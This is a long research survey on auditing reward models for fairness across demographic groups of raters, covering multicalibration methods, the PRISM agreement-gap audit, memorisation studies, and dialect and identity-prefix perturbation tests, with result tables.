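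Checking every group becomes too slow as attributes are added, since thirty binary attributes define about a billion groups. An auditor can instead train a simple model to predict, from the raters' attributes, whether the reward model will agree with them. If its predictions are accurate, the raters for whom it predicts disagreement are a badly served group. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for unfairly treated groups is as hard as this kind of learning problem, so no fast method can be guaranteed to find every such group, though ordinary methods often work.

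The choice of simple model matters. A logistic regression on age and religion would find nothing in the four-cell table unless it included a term for their combination.

Any imperfect model is "unfair" to the set of people whose choices it predicted incorrectly, as Kearns and colleagues point out. An auditor should therefore search only groups defined by simple rules, and confirm any group found on choices not used in the search.

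### Groups of texts and groups of raters

An ordinary reward model takes only text as input, so the correction procedure can shift its predictions only for groups that can be identified from the text of a pair. It can do this for prompts about religion but not for religious raters, because the text doesn't show who judged the pair.

When older and younger raters disagree about the same pairs, the model can give only one probability for each pair, as in the earlier two-group example. It could be perfectly multicalibrated over every group of texts and still be wrong for both groups of raters.

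A reward model that doesn't take the rater's group as input can pass a calibration test on rater groups only if the groups' disagreements cancel within each prediction band. For example, older raters might favor answer 1 more often than younger raters do on half the pairs in a band, and less often on the other half. To correct real differences between rater groups, the calibration procedure has to shift predictions by group, which makes the reward model group-conditioned.

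*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) gives a more general version of this limit for AI judges, which are language models that choose between two answers in place of a person. After multicalibration, part of a group's remaining error depends on how much of the judge's error the correction's input fails to capture, multiplied by how much of the group's membership that input fails to capture. If either factor is zero, this part disappears, but the paper proves that it can't be removed in general. The bound divides the product by the group's share of the data, so small groups can have the largest errors. Both factors are large when groups of raters disagree about the same text.

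Groups of texts still matter for demographic fairness. Older and younger people may ask about different topics, in which case correcting by topic helps both. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so a calibration error for one group could come from its topics or from its tastes. An auditor could separate the two by correcting for groups of texts first and then measuring the remaining error for each group of raters.

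Before either kind of audit, the auditor has to shuffle the two answers in each pair, or order them by a rule that does not depend on which one the rater chose. RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models, stores each item as a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. If an auditor kept the chosen answer first, the correction procedure would raise every predicted probability that the rater prefers the first answer to 100%. These predictions would be perfectly multicalibrated on every group, but they would not help predict which answer a rater would choose in a new pair.

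Shuffling the order of the answers can also hide a bias. Suppose a model overrates long answers. When the longer answer comes first, the model predicts that raters will pick it 70% of the time, but they pick it 60% of the time. When the shorter answer comes first, the model again predicts 70% for the first answer, but raters pick it 80% of the time. If the two orders are equally common, predictions and choices both average 70% over all pairs that differ in length. The bias shows only when the group is "pairs in which the first answer is longer."

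### What researchers have multicalibrated

The largest known use of multicalibration is at Meta. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue in *MCGRAD* that companies had made little use of it partly because they had to list the groups. Their method, MCGrad, needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains a series of small decision trees to predict the remaining errors, with the model's own prediction as an extra feature. Each branch of a tree roughly corresponds to a group within a range of scores. MCGrad repeats this in rounds until the loss on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it returns the original model.

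In live experiments on 27 models, Meta compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, which applies one correction to all predictions. MCGrad did significantly better on 24. In a separate comparison on more than 120 models, MCGrad improved log loss (the loss used to train reward models) for 88.7%. All of these models were Meta's production classifiers, not reward models.

Tax and colleagues also separate the size of an error from the strength of the evidence for it. An error of 5 points might be 20 times what chance would produce in a large group but only twice what chance would produce in a small one. An auditor of demographic groups should report both the size of the error and its ratio to chance.

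*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* applies MCGrad to a task closer to reward modelling, predicting which of two answers a person would prefer. Its method, CaLLM, asks a language model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, how confident it is that a person would prefer the first answer. MCGrad is then trained to correct this confidence using human choices and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. The paper tests CaLLM on held-out prompts for three known biases: favouring an answer because of its position, its length, or the family of models that wrote it.

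CaLLM reduced the largest calibration error by a median of 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best figures among the four rival methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM has an advantage over those methods because it learns from human choices and they do not, but it also beat simpler corrections that learn from human choices in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. On PKU, a set of safety-related prompts, it rose from about 63% to 69%.

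CaLLM did this without being told the groups. Supplying them as extra inputs helped further, as the remaining errors for position show:

| Dataset | Approximate size | Position error, groups not supplied | Position error, groups supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 13.4% | 12.5% |

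The errors grow steadily as the datasets shrink. Some of this growth is probably measurement noise, since the largest of several noisy errors tends to look big in a small sample. Either way, the pattern is discouraging for demographic audits, where a small group may have made only a few hundred choices.

CaLLM groups texts, since position, length and model family are all properties of the answers. *CHARM* (2025) also groups texts. It uses scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots, to correct reward models that overrate answers from particular language models.

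Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models themselves, but didn't compare it across groups. They used RewardBench 2, in which a model picks the best of four answers. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities and compared these with how often the model was right. More accurate models tended to be better calibrated, but the link was imperfect and was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Benchmarks like this fix the best answer in advance, so they can't show whether a reward model predicts how people with different tastes will divide between the answers.

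No published work appears to have multicalibrated a reward model over demographic groups of raters. PRISM could be used for a first attempt, at least for its larger groups, because calibration averages over many pairs. It doesn't require several members of a group to judge the same pair, as estimating the group's ceiling does.

The nearest attempt, *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), calibrates a reward model to individuals. Raj trained the model on PRISM, then fitted a slope and an offset for each participant to convert the model's score to that person's slider rating. Raj pulled both values towards the average when a participant's own ratings were too few or too noisy to trust. For 1,394 participants, the typical error on held-out ratings fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points on the 100-point scale. Without the pull towards the average, it fell only to 23.7.

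Raj also tested whether six participant attributes, including age, gender, region and education, could explain the differences between conversions. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it accounted for 1.8% of the variation in offsets. The offset measures how generously someone rates in general, so this result doesn't show that demographic groups want the same answers. The offset cancels out when the same person compares two answers, and Raj's corrections left the share of correctly ranked pairs unchanged at 68.3%.

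### Matching the split without group labels

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid choosing groups. They argue that demographic attributes explain only part of people's disagreements and that finely drawn groups have too little data. They train several weighted reward models instead of one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that score answer 1 higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if 70% of raters prefer answer 1, the models that score it higher should have 70% of the total weight. Developers can then train a separate policy with each reward model.

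Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of models is enough. The number required for a mean squared error of ε is proportional to 1/ε, however many raters there are. The reason is the same as in an opinion poll. If k models each copied the preferences of one randomly chosen rater, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would typically be within 10 percentage points of the true split. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so the researchers add models one at a time, training each on the errors left by the others.

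They tried this on four datasets, three of them judged by human raters, with an average of 3.5 to 10 judgements per pair. Sets of two to four models often matched the splits in those judgements better than any single model that gives its whole vote to one answer, and the gains levelled off at about six models. Such a single model is an easy baseline to beat, because voting for the majority answer on a pair that splits 63 to 37 has a squared error of 0.14, whereas an ordinary reward model can predict 63%. The set adds several distinct policies.

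Training such a set requires several raters per pair, which few datasets have. Because of the same shortage, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses labels from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to train a single AI judge to predict the split. Its judge therefore learns how a language model's choices vary, which may differ from how people's choices vary.

A pairwise calibrated set also doesn't show which raters disagree. Suppose raters split evenly on a pair of answers about religion and on another pair about immigration. The people who picked answer 1 on religion may be the same people who picked answer 1 on immigration, or they may be the people who picked answer 2 on immigration, and the splits look the same either way. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of raters fit the same data, so they don't try to recover the true groups.

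Whether a minority benefits depends on how a developer uses the policies. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, letting them choose a policy, or picking a policy at random according to the weights. In the earlier two-group example, picking at random would raise group B's agreement rate from 20% to 34% and lower group A's from 90% to 71%. Letting users choose could serve both groups well.

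The researchers also propose removing outliers, meaning models that disagree with the population much more often than the best single model does. This is meant to exclude extreme views, but it could also exclude a minority. The model that suits group B disagrees with 76% of all choices, more than three times the best model's 24%, so a cutoff at three times the best model's rate would remove it.

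## Audits against the choices of real people

Li and colleagues carried out the most extensive comparison of reward models with the choices of identified groups. They measured how often each of nine publicly available reward models agreed with PRISM's participants, and broke the results down by age, gender, employment, education, marital status, command of English, religion, ethnicity and location.

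### From ratings to an agreement gap

Suppose a participant rated four answers 90, 70, 55 and 20, and a reward model scores the same answers 3.1, 3.4, 1.0 and 0.2. The model reverses the order of the first two answers but agrees with the participant on the other five pairs. Li and colleagues pooled the pairs from all of a group's members, so people who talked to the chatbots for longer count for more.

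At least two-thirds of the pairs come from opening turns, the only turns that compare different chatbots, so the audit mainly measures how well a reward model chooses between chatbots. It also ignores how strongly a person prefers one response, so a rating of 90 against 20 counts the same as 71 against 70.

For each attribute, the researchers computed the agreement gap and ran Pearson's chi-squared test, which gives the probability of seeing differences this large if every group really had the same rate. They left out people who preferred not to answer, those who chose "other", and the one participant in Oceania outside Australia and New Zealand.

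The table summarises the gaps in percentage points. The last column counts the models with a probability below 5% in the chi-squared test.

| Attribute | Groups | People in the smallest group | Range of gaps, nine models | Average gap | Models below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8 to 16.1 | 11.6 | 8 |
| Command of English | 5 | 5 | 4.2 to 11.1 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7 to 8.1 | 5.9 | 8 |
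| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5 to 8.4 | 5.8 | 9 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5 to 6.0 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0 to 5.4 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3 to 5.3 | 3.7 | 8 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0 to 7.3 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8 to 5.6 | 2.5 | 4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that location, ethnicity and religion matter most. The gaps between groups are larger for command of English than for location or ethnicity, but only five participants described their English as basic, so those gaps often aren't statistically significant.

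The religion gaps have a similar weakness. The groups include three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions, so a 16-point gap may reflect a few individuals rather than the religious group as a whole. The location gaps are smaller but more reliable, since even the smallest location group has 43 people. Whether the gaps in general exceed noise is a broader question.

The ethnicity and location gaps probably come from many of the same people, so they do not count as two separate findings. PRISM has 117 Black or African participants and 114 participants living in Africa, and the two groups gave nearly the same average rating to the answers they saw (70.3 and 71.3).

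The groups also judged different material, because participants wrote their own prompts. Conversations on freely chosen topics made up 58% of the exchanges for people with basic English but 38% for people who called themselves fluent. A group's low agreement rate could therefore come from its prompts rather than its preferences, and Li and colleagues did not adjust for this.

### What the groups said they wanted

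Before the audit, Li and colleagues checked whether the groups wanted different things from a chatbot. PRISM's survey had asked participants to rate the importance of qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety from 0 to 100. The researchers compared the groups' ratings with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings together and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher.

Many differences between groups were far too large to be due to chance. Religious groups differed in how much they wanted a chatbot to reflect their values, and ethnic groups differed in how much they wanted creativity. Black and African participants tended to give higher scores to creativity, diversity of viewpoints and personalisation. Overall, the groups differed most on values, creativity, safety and diversity, and much less on factuality, fluency and helpfulness.

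Part of this pattern could come from how people use a slider. Participants' average scores for factuality, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 90, which leaves a generous rater little room to go higher. The four qualities on which groups differed most also had the lowest averages, from 54 for values to 81 for safety. Black and African participants also rated the chatbots' answers higher, so some of their higher scores for creativity and diversity may reflect a general tendency to rate generously. Li and colleagues compared raw averages, so their results can't distinguish this tendency from a stronger preference for those qualities.

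They repeated the test on two other sets of ratings, in which participants judged how well their chosen answer had performed and explained why they had picked it. Differences by religion, ethnicity and location mostly appeared again. But age groups, which had differed sharply in the survey on the importance of values, showed no reliable difference on any quality in the two later sets.

Stated priorities are also a poor guide to where the reward models fail. The strongest result in the whole survey analysis was that the genders differ on safety, yet gender has the smallest agreement gaps. (The test detects small differences between men and women easily, because PRISM has almost 700 of each.)

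Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined whether PRISM's participants reward the qualities they say they want. To adjust for some people rating everything highly, they compared each person's rating of a quality with that person's own average. They then related these priorities to participants' ratings of 29,347 opening answers, comparing only answers to the same prompt.

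People who highly prioritized a quality gave better ratings to chatbots that other participants had found strong on it, but not to answers that scored higher on a text measure of the same quality. Features that the survey did not cover, such as length, formatting and refusal wording, were at least as strongly related to ratings as the text measures.

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict choices they had held back. Information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of everybody's choices improved it by 1.11. With a median of six conversations per person, they could estimate individual tastes only roughly. Still, the results make it harder to conclude from groups' different priorities that the reward model fails them because it ignores those priorities. Some of the gaps in agreement may come from harder prompts or less consistent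 raters.

### Where the gaps might come from

Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven supply of raters causes the gaps by location and ethnicity, and that gender and education matter less because raters are more evenly spread across them. The audit can't test either idea without profiles of the original raters. Explanations based on raters also don't apply to some of the training data. At least four of the nine models learned partly from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4, not a person, judged the answers. Any link between those labels and a rater's country would have to come through GPT-4's own training.

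The researchers' other two explanations, preference data and model size, are at least visible in the results:

| Reward model | Parameters, billions | Base model | Religion gap | Location gap | Gender gap | Average, nine attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-gemma2-2B | 2 | Gemma 2 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 3 | Llama 3.2 | 12.7 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | Qwen2.5 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
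| Eurus-RM-7b | 7 | Mistral | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 7 | Mistral | 14.9 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8 | Llama 3 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8 | Llama 3 | 10.0 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| tulu-v2.5-13b | 13 | Llama 2 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 | Gemma 2 | 16.1 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

Li and colleagues' results hardly support their statement that larger models tend to be fairer, a tendency they warn may be due to differences in training data. The largest model has the smallest gaps by age, English and ethnicity but the largest by religion, and the second-largest model has the highest average gap of all. The average gaps of the three models with 7 billion parameters range from 4.4 to 6.4, nearly as wide a range as across all nine models.

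The case for training data is better. RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b have similar base models (Li and colleagues list the same version of Mistral for both), but their preference data overlap only in UltraFeedback. RM-Mistral-7B was also trained on several collections of human judgements, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, while Eurus-RM-7b was trained on a dataset of reasoning problems and one on safety. RM-Mistral-7B's gaps are 5.0 points larger by religion, 4.5 by English and 3.0 by location, but its gaps by gender, education and marital status are smaller, so neither model is fairer on every attribute.

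The base model seems to matter too, based on a comparison Li and colleagues don't discuss. The two GRM models share a training dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs but start from different base models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Their averages are close, at 5.9 and 5.5, but the Gemma version's religion gap is 4.9 points smaller and its marital-status gap is 5.0 points larger. Changing the base model while keeping the data seems to move individual gaps about as much as changing the data while keeping the base model.

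Two pairs of models are too few to settle this, especially with groups so small. A proper test would involve training many reward models from one base, varying only whose choices they learn from, and repeating each run to see how much the gaps change by chance.

### A cross-check without raters

Li and colleagues also ran a check on a second dataset, CIVICS, a collection of statements on public issues from governments and other organisations in several countries. Up to three people labelled each statement with the values it expresses, such as equality or accessibility. The researchers scored the English versions with a reward model and averaged the scores by country. Italian statements scored highest, at 2.24, followed by German (1.83) and French (1.68). Canadian statements averaged 0.70 and Australian statements 0.65.

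CIVICS doesn't really confirm the geographic gaps in PRISM, although the paper interprets it that way. Nobody in CIVICS chose between two answers, so there is no agreement rate to compute. The scores show which texts the reward model favours, but those texts differ in subject and style, and the Italian, German and French ones are translations. The country ranking also fits poorly with another part of the same paper, where answers written from a North American point of view scored among the highest. PRISM therefore remains the only evidence for the agreement gaps.

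### Small groups and two kinds of average

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence on small groups in *MixDPO*. They studied language models trained directly on people's choices with DPO. In one experiment they trained a version of Llama with about a billion parameters on PRISM, and in another they used the English part of Community Alignment. For test pairs they computed a preference margin, which is the trained model's log-probability for the preferred answer minus its log-probability for the other. A larger margin means the model favours the rater's choice more strongly.

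When raters were grouped by education, the groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have lower margins than the average in both datasets. The kind of average used affects how visible this is. A micro average counts every comparison equally, while a macro average counts every group equally. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of 900 choices from one group and 50% of 100 choices from another. The micro average is 68%, close to the large group's rate. The macro average is 60%, which makes the small group's lower agreement easier to see.

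The macro average has the opposite weakness, since it gives a group with a few choices as much weight as a group with thousands. Imai and colleagues drew only 425 test examples from each dataset. If their PRISM sample had the same mix of education levels as the full dataset, it contained about 180 examples from people with a bachelor's degree, four from people who had finished only primary school, and one from someone who had not finished it. In a macro average, that single example would count as much as the 180. An auditor should report both averages, along with the number of people in each group.

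Imai and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no group labels. Ordinary DPO models every choice as a preference of the same strength. Their method, MixDPO, lets the strength vary from choice to choice and learns its distribution from the data. On PRISM, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, margins rose or held steady in every demographic group they examined.

That is encouraging but hard to interpret. Doubling every margin would not change which answer the model ranks first, so larger margins can mean more confidence instead of more agreement. In a separate test, GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of a model not yet trained on preferences. MixDPO's win rate on PRISM was 60% to 62%, depending on the version, against 51% for ordinary DPO. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts don't show whether people with little schooling would like the answers better.

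### What reward models learn about their raters

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, examined the same two datasets with a different method. They trained a reward model 25 times on random selections of raters, so that each preference pair was in the training data 20 times and out of it five times. For each pair they compared the average probability that the model gave to the rater's choice in the two cases. If the probability is 0.9 when the model has trained on the pair and 0.4 when it has not, the model has memorised that choice without learning a rule that predicts it.

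They then related these results to dozens of features of the answers, the conversation and the rater. In PRISM, the identity of the chatbot that wrote each answer explained much more of the reward model's performance than facts about the rater, which explained only a modest part. The reward model had learned to recognise the styles of chatbots that people usually liked, and it did badly on new pairs where the rater preferred an unpopular chatbot's answer.

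This finding is compatible with the gaps in Li and colleagues' audit. A feature's importance is averaged over all pairs, so a large error for three Sikh participants would barely affect it, whereas the agreement gap can depend entirely on those three. The reward models also differ, since Verhoeven and colleagues trained theirs on PRISM and Li and colleagues tested finished models. But the finding suggests that religion or ethnicity accounts for little of the error in PRISM as a whole.

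In Community Alignment, by contrast, facts about the rater were the second most important source of memorisation, mainly because the model predicted unseen choices much less well for people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for a reason but found no difference in these people's English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The group did differ in how it was recruited, as nearly all of its members came from a second round that the dataset's creators had added to reach people with less education.

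The model could be responding to education, to something about the second round, or to both, and an auditor can't tell which from these data. The same problem may affect the low margins that Imai and colleagues found for small education groups in Community Alignment, since both papers used that dataset's English data. By comparison, only two of the nine models in Li and colleagues' audit had a reliable education gap on PRISM, where recruitment was not split this way. Anyone who later adds an underrepresented group to a dataset should recruit some people from the other groups at the same time, so that an auditor can distinguish the effect of the group from the effect of the recruitment round.

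Verhoeven and colleagues also sorted PRISM's pairs by how well the model predicted them and used GPT-5 to describe what each set had in common. Pairs that the model predicted only moderately well, even after training on them, often contained answers that took a side on a controversial political subject. One would expect this if raters with opposing views judged similar answers, because a single score can't fit both views. The researchers call these results tentative. Unlike PRISM, Community Alignment records political orientation, so an auditor could use it to measure agreement rates for political groups directly.

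### Newer reward models

All nine reward models in Li and colleagues' audit are open, and developers built them on language models released between 2023 and 2024. The answers the reward models judged are from late 2023, when chatbots differed more obviously in quality. Chen and colleagues discarded 670 of PRISM's opening answers because they were shorter than three words, and most of these came from a single chatbot. Choosing between two answers from current models is harder, and taste probably plays a larger part. PRISM can't show whether the agreement gaps would be larger or smaller for those answers.

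Most studies of newer reward models have not audited them against the choices of people from different groups. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading open model, on PRISM's choices, but as a baseline for their country-specific models rather than to audit its gaps across groups. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) covers at least 24 models, and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* tests another version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Both papers score prepared texts and do not use choices made by people from different groups.

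No AI laboratory appears to have published an audit of its own reward models against the choices of demographic groups. Researchers at Meta helped create Community Alignment, but Zhang and colleagues used their survey of people's preferences to examine 21 language models, not the reward models behind them. A laboratory that knows who its raters were could retrain a reward model without those from one country and see whether the gap for that country grows. This would test the explanation that Li and colleagues could only suggest.

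## Tests that change the text and watch the score

An auditor who has no raters from a group can still test the reward model by taking a text, changing a feature associated with the group, such as the dialect, and comparing the scores before and after. If nothing else has changed, the difference is the effect of that feature. The test is inexpensive and can cover groups that have only a handful of members in PRISM.

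It is hard to change one feature of a text without changing others. Rewriting an answer in another dialect can also make it clumsier, longer or vaguer, and the score may drop for that reason. It also matters whether the auditor changes the answer or the prompt. If the reward model penalizes a style of answer, the penalty shapes the policy, but a fixed penalty on a style of prompt cancels out when training compares answers to the same prompt.

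### The same pairs in two dialects

Mire and colleagues started from RewardBench and removed the items containing code, leaving 1,843 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Software then translated everything into African American Language (AAL) using 20 fixed rules, ten for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For example, it dropped the verb and the possessive from a question about "my partner's iPhone PIN". The researchers scored both versions with 17 reward models and counted how often each model ranked the chosen answer first.

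Average accuracy fell from 78% in White Mainstream English to 74% in AAL. All 17 models did worse, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On the iPhone question, one model scored a refusal higher in the mainstream version but scored the answer that gave away the PIN higher in the AAL version. On a question about where to euthanise a sick dog, another model scored a sympathetic answer that recommended a vet higher in the mainstream version but a flat refusal higher in the AAL version.

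The models must make these errors because they are worse at telling good answers from bad ones in AAL. A uniform penalty on the dialect would lower both scores in a translated pair and leave the ranking unchanged, since both answers are in AAL. This weakness is separate from a preference for mainstream English. RM-Mistral-7B had the strongest such preference in the translated text, but its accuracy fell by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

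Interpreting the 4-point drop also requires assuming that the chosen answer is still the better one after translation. Three AAL speakers judged each grammar rule to be right at least 91% of the time, which gives this assumption some support. But translation makes more changes to a long answer than to a short one, so it could damage one answer more than the other. The labels come from annotators or from pairing a strong language model's answer with a weak one's, not from AAL speakers. The drop therefore measures how well reward models judge text in AAL, not how well they predict what its speakers prefer.

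Unusual spelling of any kind might have a similar effect. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, partly tests this on language models that answered reasoning problems. Rewriting the problems in AAL lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 points, while random character changes and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. These were not reward models, but the result makes it less likely that the dialect affects scores only through its unusual spelling.

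### The original version tends to win

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the mainstream and AAL versions of the same answer. In the software-translated text, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In 2,365 pairs written by people, six models reliably favoured the mainstream version, nine favoured AAL and two showed no reliable difference. The average difference in these pairs was 0.07 standard deviations in favour of AAL.

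The direction of the rewriting could explain this. The RewardBench texts began in mainstream English, and software rewrote them in AAL. Most of the human-written pairs began as tweets in AAL, and people rewrote them in mainstream English. In both datasets the original version did at least slightly better on average, so the reward models may favour text that nobody has rewritten. The software's output does read oddly. Linguistics students who speak AAL rated its spelling rules 4.7 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.0 for naturalness. An auditor could test this explanation with a set of pairs in which half the originals are in each dialect.

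Mire and colleagues instead attribute the discrepancy to the fact that tweets have no prompt and look little like chatbot answers. Both explanations could be right.

People write more natural dialect than software does, but they also change more of the content. Elle compared the versions with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where identical texts score 1, rule-based dialect rewrites scored above 0.98 and unrelated texts averaged 0.41. Human rewrites scored 0.92, slightly less than text with random characters inserted. The human rewrites in this comparison came from the collection of tweets that supplied 2,019 of the 2,365 human-written pairs.

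In a third experiment, Mire and colleagues varied only the dialect of the answer to each prompt, again using software-translated text. On average, the models scored the mainstream English answer 0.62 standard deviations higher when the prompt was in mainstream English and 0.57 higher when it was in AAL. Because the user's own dialect made almost no difference, training on these scores would push a chatbot towards mainstream English for everyone.

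Not every AAL speaker would object to that. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is more clearly a harm, because no user benefits from a reward model that mistakes a bad answer for a good one.

### When only the question changes

Elle tested ten newer reward models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems. Each problem appeared in standard English and in AAL, with the same correct answer both times. Eight of the ten models gave the two versions reliably different average scores, but they did not all favour the same version. The average gap ranged from 0.48 in favour of standard English to 0.22 in favour of AAL.

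The direction of the difference also varied with the task. Across all ten models, answers to programming problems scored 0.43 higher when the question was in standard English. Answers to logic problems scored 0.08 higher when the question was in AAL, and answers to planning problems scored 0.14 higher. Mathematics showed no reliable difference. None of these effects was larger than a quarter of a standard deviation. The averages pool raw scores from models with very different scales, so they mostly reflect the models whose scores vary most.

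Two reward models from the research institute Ai2, both built from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, gave opposite results. The one built on the base version favoured standard English by 0.41, and the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAL by 0.19. The starting model is an obvious possible explanation. But Elle did not train any models, and one reward model of each kind is not enough to show whether a second training run would flip the sign again.

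These findings conflict with those of Mire and colleagues less than they seem to. One paper changes the answer and the other changes the question, and a reward model could penalise answers in AAL while giving inconsistent scores after questions in AAL. The papers also test different reward models. Elle did not measure how often reward models choose the better of two answers in AAL, so its results do not contradict the 4-point loss of accuracy.

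The real disagreement is over whether reward models penalise AAL in general. The evidence favours Elle's description of the preference as unstable, because the only consistent penalty appears in software-translated text, while the human-written pairs and the reasoning problems both give mixed results. The two results also affect training differently. A gap that depends only on the question usually cancels out, but it could still do harm if developers kept only the answers above a fixed score, because answers to questions in one dialect would fall below it more often.

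Elle also scored isolated word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than fragments found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence about dialect, since "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English.

### Stating the group outright

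An auditor can add one sentence to a text instead of rewriting all of it. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short statements such as "I am a woman." in front of answers. Unlike translating an answer into another dialect, this leaves every word of it unchanged.

They trained their own reward models on public preference data and reported one case in detail, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters trained on comments from a legal advice forum on Reddit, with upvotes used in place of raters' choices. When the same answer was introduced once by a woman and once by a man, the model scored the woman's version higher 90% of the time. It scored a Black writer's version higher than a white writer's 79% of the time.

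Those figures make the bias look overwhelming, but a preference between identical answers can come from a tiny difference in score. Kumar and colleagues therefore also put the statements in front of answers that differed in quality:

| Statement before the better answer | Statement before the worse answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79.1% |
| Woman | Man | 84.9% |
| Man | Woman | 69.9% |
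| Black | White | 86.2% |
| White | Black | 68.9% |

The statements raised or lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points. The writer's stated gender or race nearly always decided between identical answers, but it changed the outcome in only a minority of real comparisons. The change in accuracy is still large for a sentence irrelevant to the legal advice. When both answers had the same statement, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

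The model also usually scored an answer higher with almost any introduction than with none. An answer introduced by a man scored higher than the same answer with no introduction 93% of the time, and one introduced by a Black writer did so 99% of the time. Some of the effect may therefore come from adding any personal sentence. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the answer with no introduction would help separate this from the effect of the writer's identity.

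Seven language models, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters, all showed strong preferences between statements after training on the legal advice data. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the preference data, and they report that adding altered examples to the training data reduces it. The preference data are a likely source, but the models had already been trained on large amounts of web text, which may also have contributed.

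A chatbot wouldn't normally begin an answer by announcing its race or gender, and the researchers present the statements only as a diagnostic tool. Even so, this reward model gave higher scores to answers from writers who said they were Black, while the models in the dialect tests often gave lower scores to answers in AAL. An auditor who tested only the explicit statement would conclude that there was no bias against Black users.

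### Academic fields as occupations

Song and colleagues use existing text without rewriting it. They collected the titles and abstracts of 2,000 papers in each of eight fields from arXiv, an online repository of research papers, and treated each field as an occupational group. The fields were physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, systems science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. Each prompt asked for an abstract to fit a given title, and the answer was the real abstract. They chose this design because different groups ask different questions, so a test that gives everyone the same prompt misses part of how people use chatbots.

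All eight reward models gave significantly different average scores to the fields. For every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed. With 16,000 abstracts, however, even a small difference is statistically significant. The paper's F statistics, which compare the variation between fields with the variation within them, imply that the field accounts for 3% to 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

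The paper ranks the models by a different measure, the largest difference between two fields divided by the model's average score. If the highest field averages 3, the lowest averages 1, and the overall average is 2, the measure is 100%. Adding 10 to every score leaves the model's predictions unchanged but lowers the measure to 17%, and subtracting 3 instead makes it −200%. The paper's figures of 263% and −112% arise in this way.

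| Reward model | Largest difference divided by average score | Share of variation due to field | Rank on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 10% | 3% | 2 |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 82% | 6% | 8 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 40% | 6% | 16 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | −112% | 9% | 12 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 111% | 11% | 22 |
| tulu-v2.5-13b | 263% | 14% | 19 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 12% | 16% | 1 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 87% | 18% | 23 |

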